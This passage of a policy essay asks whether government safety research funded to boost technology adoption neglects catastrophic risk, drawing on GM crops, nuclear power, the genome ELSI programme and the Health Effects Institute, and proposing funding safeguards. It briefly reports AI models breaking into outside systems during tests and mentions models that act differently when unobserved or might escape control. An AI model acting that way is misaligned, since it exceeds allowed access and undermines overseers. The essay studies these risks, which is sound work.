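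Kahan and Rejeski feared that public conflict could stifle nanotechnology, as they thought it had stifled nuclear power and GM crops. They wanted every major funding programme on nanotechnology or its risks to include research on how to communicate risk. Such research could make public debate better informed, but it would not help determine whether a particle is toxic. A funder who wants adoption and learns that findings alone don't persuade people has a reason to move money from research on hazards to research on how people respond to information about them.

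### Who could be persuaded?

Honest research also can't raise people's confidence on average if their confidence is already reasonable. Suppose people reasonably think a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a study will settle the matter. The study will raise their confidence to 100 percent in eight cases out of ten and cut it to zero in the other two, so the average stays at 80 percent.

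Adoption can still change, because buyers differ in how sure they need to be. A shopper who is content to be 70 percent sure is already using the product, so the study can only drive him away. A hospital that insists on being 95 percent sure isn't buying yet, and the study has an 80 percent chance of making it a customer.

Safety research may be more likely to raise adoption if the funder knows more than the public and has good grounds to expect a reassuring answer, as the Atomic Energy Commission thought it did when it paid for the Reactor Safety Study. Adoption may also become more likely if the researchers can fix the problems they find, as Colvin's group did with toxic fullerenes, because the technology then becomes safer. The adoption argument is therefore most convincing for research that comes with remedies, and for buyers who are waiting for proof.

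### AI is distrusted and widely used

Most consumers don't seem to be avoiding AI. More than a billion people now use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one in four US adults uses a chatbot every day, and that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024. But Pew also found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18 to 9 percent.

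Question wording doesn't explain Americans' negative views of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys that asked different questions, and every one found more negative views than positive ones. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which the polling company Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West."

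Distrust can slow adoption even while the number of users climbs. For example, if half of a country's adults use AI and another tenth would use it if they trusted it, distrust is holding adoption down by that tenth. Some of the use is also reluctant. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, people said that technology companies had put AI into their search engines and email without giving them a choice. Counting these people as adopters makes AI look more accepted than it is.

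It is also unclear whether more knowledge would raise adoption. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* describes surveys from 2020 to 2026 in which more Americans came to see AI as a risk as they learned more about it. But AI also changed a great deal over those years, so learning about it may not have caused the worry.

Whether safety research raises adoption depends largely on what people are worried about. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many thought it should prioritise protecting workers, findings that *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow,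 2026) also reports. Alignment research could help keep AI under human control, but it has little to offer Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Research that makes those trucks more reliable would bring the loss of work he fears closer.

Surveys about barriers to using AI also support different research from surveys about fears of it. In the Tony Blair Institute's British survey, the most common complaint about using AI was that people did not trust its outputs, which is an argument for reliability work. But when the Quinnipiac poll asked Americans in September 2026 whether future AI could threaten human survival, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned, although many people with that fear already use AI. A government that wanted more users would fund reliability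 work, but it would also have to fund catastrophic-risk research if it took the public's fears seriously.

### Buyers who wait for proof

Hospitals, banks and armed forces are more like the buyer who needs 95 percent. They may have to answer to a regulator, a court or a bereaved family, and they can't drop a system as easily as someone can stop using a chatbot. Whether they buy may well depend on evidence of reliability. AI Forge is based on this hypothesis, and its backers could test it by offering the same system to similar hospitals, some with an independent assessment and some without, and comparing how many in each group buy it.

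The evidence these buyers accept will affect which research they encourage. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95 percent sure that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one scan in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 scans in a row without a serious mistake, which a large hospital could check fairly soon. To be equally sure of fewer than one in a million, it would need about 3 million. Testing on that scale is impractical for a single hospital, so it would have to rely on other evidence, perhaps a mathematical proof or an understanding of how the system works. Buyers who insist on the stricter standard therefore create demand for research that buyers who accept the looser one don't need.

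Proving that a technology is safe may not be enough to persuade a government that also answers to voters. The EU authorised the GM maize in 1998 after a formal safety assessment, but nineteen governments later banned its cultivation.

### After the break-ins

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had entered outside systems during tests. If visible failures put buyers off, this was a likely time to see the effect.

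Opinion polls are weak evidence of the effect, because opinion was already poor. Four of the five surveys that Roser compared had finished before OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. Pew's figure for concern was 52 percent that June, the same as in 2023. A Gallup survey in May found that Americans had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. In the fifth survey, in October, most Americans said AI was bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Its question was different from those in the other four, so the results don't show whether the break-ins made people more hostile.

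Sales figures would be more relevant but also hard to interpret, because a company's revenue can keep growing after a scandal and still be lower than it would have been. Detecting a loss would require comparing companies that disclosed break-ins with similar ones that didn't, and allowing for new models and price cuts. One might expect a small effect, because the break-ins happened in tests and the victims were outsiders whose losses gave customers little reason to cancel a subscription. Some buyers may even have seen the break-ins as a sign that the models were capable.

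The political effect is easier to see. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, while President Trump resisted the idea. A failure could therefore hold back adoption through new laws even if no customer leaves. That is closer to what happened with GM crops, and Casper and colleagues warned of this kind of backlash.

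### What happens to the money

An official who funds safety research to raise adoption could cut the funding after learning that adoption is rising anyway. For example, a second round of the Alignment Project would now be harder to defend as a way to raise adoption.

Funding for the European programme rose instead. It spent roughly €5 million a year up to 2000 and €20 million a year in the decade after, although the public remained unconvinced. Officials may have treated continuing distrust as a reason to do more. They also had practical needs, such as detecting GM ingredients and keeping GM and ordinary crops apart. A disappointing result can therefore lead to more funding as well as less, though part of the European increase paid for communication and new products.

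A more serious difficulty is that even a programme with mostly favourable findings could reduce adoption, if the GMO-Compass team was right that alarming findings get far more attention than reassuring ones. Suppose nine reassuring studies each raise the share of people willing to use a product by a tenth of a percentage point, and one alarming study lowers it by two points. Overall, the programme would lower that share by 1.1 points.

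Monitoring of Europe's GM maize shows how this can affect what people look for. The company that holds the authorisation must report on the crop every year. For its latest report it found 455 scientific publications and discarded 446 after a quick look at their titles and abstracts, without giving its criteria. Anses asked for the criteria and named two discarded studies it considered relevant. Its experts also wanted the company to watch for teosinte, a wild relative of maize that grows as a weed in Spain, because researchers had shown that crosses between the two could carry the insecticide. This might help insects become resistant. The company replied that teosinte was a general farming problem and did not belong in the safety report.

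The company may be right that the danger is small, and the French experts' employer is hardly neutral, since France has banned the crop. But a seller gains very little by finding such a problem. The experts could pursue the issue because European law requires the monitoring whether or not it helps sell maize.

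## Which funding arrangements protect work on catastrophic risk?

Governments that fund AI safety research to encourage adoption could also use rules to stop that motive from deciding which dangers researchers study.

Disclosure, which requires researchers to say who paid them, is the most familiar rule against a funder's influence and almost the only one that anyone has tested. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), a review in *Research Integrity and Peer Review*, covers 81 papers about such policies in drug and medical device research. Most of the papers dealt only with disclosure, which did little to reduce bias. In one survey, American obstetricians and gynaecologists said doctors should discount claims by researchers with a financial interest, but in a randomised experiment, doctors from the same professional body did not discount them.

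Disclosure would probably help even less when safety research is funded to promote adoption. British ministers announced that motive in press releases, but knowing it doesn't get missing projects funded. The review calls for research on other remedies and suggests that more countries copy Italy, which taxes drug companies to pay for research in the public interest. So far, the evidence on stronger remedies comes mostly from single cases.

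### A commission or open grants

A government can give the safety money to an agency that doesn't promote the technology. Congress did so when it split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, though the new regulator kept the old research agenda for four years. Michael Yesley, who coordinated the Energy Department's ELSI programme when it began, similarly argued that an independent commission would have served the public better than grants from the genome project's own managers.

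Yesley had been staff director of such a commission. Congress created it in 1974 to set rules for research on human beings, after revelations about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Its five scientists and six non-scientists met in public every month for four years, and the agency that paid for their work had no say in it. They decided what they needed to know, then sent staff and consultants to find out. The health secretary had to carry out their recommendations or explain why not, and the government turned most of the recommendations into regulations.

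The ELSI programme had no such body. The scientists who ran the genome project also set the boundaries of the research on its effects, and nobody had the job of turning the results into policy. Yesley thought the programme worked as a quality improvement programme for genetics. He found no awards on embryonic stem cells among roughly 800, and complained that the programme had ignored biological warfare. Biological warfare is the better example, because the possible harm is enormous and no patient or clinic would ask for research on it, whereas stem cells are only loosely connected to the genome project.

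Juengst had already defended the grants in 1996, calling the network of funded scholars an "un-commission." He argued that commissions are temporary and depend on politicians while they last. Several federal ethics panels, including one on embryo research, had recently ended in frustration. A scholar with a grant can follow a subject for years and is freer to publish unwelcome views. Scholars can also study an unexpected danger, while a commission may have to ignore anything outside its remit.

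One of his examples is the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a workshop in 1993, a historian predicted that the plan would provoke opposition in the Third World. ELSI had partly funded his study of earlier research on blood and race. He was right, and both NIH and the Energy Department held back from the project. This shows that funded critics can help stop a project, but it was easier for the agencies to decline a new one than it would have been to slow down the one they were already running.

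Yesley and Juengst recommended arrangements that partly serve different purposes. A commission can force officials to respond, but four years is too short for research on a danger that may be decades away. Open grants suit that research better, but only "as long as the funding is there," as Juengst conceded. A government could combine the two by having an independent body list neglected dangers and requiring the home agency to fund research on each of them or publish its reasons for refusing. The body would need its own money, since the ELSI working group, whose staff the genome centre paid, fared worse than the centre in their 1996 dispute.

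Placing a programme close to the scientists didn't guarantee that they listened to it. NHGRI's *ELSI Assessment Panel (EAP) Report* (2008) describes a programme that many observers considered too isolated within the institute, with no effective advisory process and poor communication between its staff and senior leaders. The panel still wanted the institute to fund questions that did not serve its own science, and thought the tension between those questions and the science could be healthy. It also wanted more money for studies that scholars proposed themselves. The main grants for such studies had fallen from almost 90 percent of the programme's awards in 2003 to just under 60 percent in 2007, as the institute paid for new research centres.

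### Safety researchers inside technical projects

In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) drew a different lesson from the genome project. They wrote that many people thought ELSI research had changed neither policy nor technical work. They therefore advised governments to build research on AI ethics and safety into technical projects as far as possible, and to set aside extra money to teach young researchers about ethics. They also wanted public funding for research on how to control advanced AI, which scientists were doing at the time mostly in their own time or with private money.

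Their view of ELSI is too harsh, because its scholars did persuade genome scientists to change how they recruited DNA donors. But the case for integration in AI doesn't depend on that view. Researchers studying whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching need access to the model. They can also change a design more easily while engineers are still working on it.

Researchers may have to give up some independence to get access, as the ethics researchers who spoke to Greenbaum found. The Atomic Energy Commission is a more serious example. Its safety researchers had all the expertise and equipment they could expect, but the head of their division gave priority to the breeder reactor.

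The division's control of the budget was a bigger problem than its location. A safety team could work inside an AI project while an outside body paid its salaries, decided on renewals and guaranteed its right to publish. The contract would also have to guarantee access to the model, or the project's leader could withhold it. One drawback is that engineers might be less open with colleagues they couldn't dismiss. A team inside a project is also badly placed to ask whether the project should exist, so some money would still have to go to people outside it.

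### Shared money, separate control

American research on air pollution shows how companies can pay for studies without choosing them. A 1977 law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes the result as "dueling, defensive science." In 1980 the two sides set up the institute, an independent non-profit, to do research that both could trust. The EPA provides half of the institute's core funds, according to the agency's *Grantee Research Project Results*, and the motor industry provides the rest.

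According to Participedia, a website about public participation, the institute's research committee picks a subject and invites applications for studies. A temporary panel judges the scientific quality of the applications, and the committee selects studies that fit together as a programme. The board of directors then reviews the choices and checks that the selection was independent.

Industry money without such controls can produce very different research. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* examines a study of secondhand smoke exposure that the tobacco industry funded to prevent restrictions on smoking at work. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds was heavily involved in designing and running the study, but the publications never made this clear. The researchers also combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that didn't.

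Suppose, for example, that people breathe in 10 units of smoke in offices that allow smoking, none in offices that ban it, and 5 in smokers' homes. If 70 percent of the offices in a study have bans, the average office exposure is 3 units, so offices look safer than smokers' homes. Yet people in the offices without bans breathe in twice as much smoke as people in those homes.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) is the main outside assessment of the Health Effects Institute's early record. Officials from the agency and the industry told the auditors that the institute's work was credible and objective, and their agreement carries some weight because the two sides had worked together so poorly before. But the institute had completed only 4 of its 49 projects, so the officials were judging it mostly on its procedures. GAO also reported that the government got $2 of research for every dollar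 it spent, a ratio that follows from the industry paying half.

More recent praise comes from the institute and its sponsor. The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) says its research has played a "prominent and critical role" in informing American air quality standards. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), which reports a $25 million grant for 2015 to 2020, calls the science impartial. Better evidence of impartiality is that EPA and the motor vehicle industry have both funded the institute for more than forty years, since either would probably have stopped if it thought the other controlled the results. The institute has also extended the model to oil and gas. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton alongside EPA and a private foundation, and HEI Energy's *Our mission* promises a board with no ties to any of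 them.

This arrangement protects a study's findings better than it protects the choice of what to study. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency rated at least 44 percent of the institute's research as highly relevant to current regulation and policy, and GAO suggested that the agency and the institute confer more closely to produce more projects of that kind. Favoring such projects makes sense for exhaust fumes, which people were already breathing. But a study of how a future AI system might escape control could score low by the same measure, and a ministry and an AI company might both be content to leave it out.

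An AI version would therefore need a founding document that requires work on catastrophic risk. It would also need a reason for companies to keep paying. Vehicle makers had a legal duty to test their emissions, but an AI company that contributes voluntarily could threaten to leave if it disliked a project. A compulsory levy like Italy's would remove that threat.

### Money for named problems

If a rule reserves money for "safety", an agency can spend it all on everyday faults and still comply. The agency has less freedom if the rule reserves the money for a named problem, such as designing tests that a model can't recognise as tests. But naming the problem isn't enough. The genome project's ethics programme neglected patents for a long time, even though patents were a named problem.

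Somebody therefore has to check the portfolio. The 2008 audit of nanotechnology research found water filters among the safety projects because outsiders read the project files. Such an audit can be small. If an agency lists 60 projects as catastrophic-risk work and 12 of them are really about something else, an auditor who reads 10 at random has about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12. The agency would need to publish its definitions in advance, because many alignment projects serve both catastrophic-risk reduction and adoption, and the agency could otherwise argue over every case.

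A list of named problems can also go out of date. Consent in family studies was not on any of the ELSI programme's lists, but it led to some of the programme's most useful work. A funder could reserve part of the budget for named dangers, leave the rest open and revise the list every few years.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a different reserve, with funders setting aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent safety claims. Teams would compete for the money by proposing credible ways to prove a claim wrong. For a budget the size of Britain's £27 million Alignment Project, the reserve would be £1.35 million to £2.7 million, or three to six grants of average size. Navaie also wants random checks on whether researchers have released the data and code they promised, and a lottery to decide which major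 claims outsiders must verify. The lottery would make it harder for a laboratory to shield an important claim from scrutiny.

The case for refutation grants rests partly on a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. However, one person sorted all the papers, and the sample is so small that the 95 percent interval for the share citing such a check runs up to 28 percent. These checks could therefore be uncommon rather than almost unknown. A separate review of eight influential papers gives a somewhat better impression. Navaie describes their scores for independent verification as near zero, but the averages in three of the four research areas were between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

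Refutation grants would be especially useful for catastrophic risk, because nobody can wait for a disaster to find out that a reassuring study was wrong. They might be hard to defend to a minister who wants adoption, since a successful team would take away a reason to trust the technology, so it would help to protect the money in advance. Refuters can only test claims that somebody has made, and they will have little to examine on loss of control if an agency funds no research on it. These grants would therefore work best alongside funding reserved for named dangers. Navaie presents the wider scheme as a proposal that still needs trials.

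### Donors with other motives

Philanthropists don't have to promise growth or win elections, so they can fund research that a ministry focused on adoption would leave out, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Resolution. Philanthropists could also fund the subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

Funding from outside government can also support critics who would lose credibility if they took government money. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, was concerned about the same issues the ELSI programme covered but refused to apply for its grants in order to keep its views independent. Such a group is free to ask whether a technology programme should go ahead at all.

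Philanthropic funding can leave a field dependent on a few donors. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that projects outside the dominant funders' priorities are less likely to start. In AI safety, those priorities may also reflect a fairly small community. Navaie cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the part of the field with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They found close networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

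Having several funders is a safeguard only if they make different mistakes. If each of three funders has a 30 percent chance of overlooking some danger, and they judge independently, the chance that all three overlook it is less than 3 percent. If all three follow the same advisers, the chance is still 30 percent. Britain's Alignment Project and the grant to Resolution are not fully independent, because some of the scientists who ran the Alignment Project went on to found Resolution. They may well be the best people for both jobs, but work on a danger they underrate could go unfunded under both arrangements.

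Donors can also change their minds, and no legislature can order an audit of their grants as senators did for nanotechnology. A ministry might treat a large private grant as a reason not to fund the subject. A donor could reduce the risk of shared blind spots by letting people outside its usual network give away part of the money. It would have to accept some choices that its own staff saw as mistakes.
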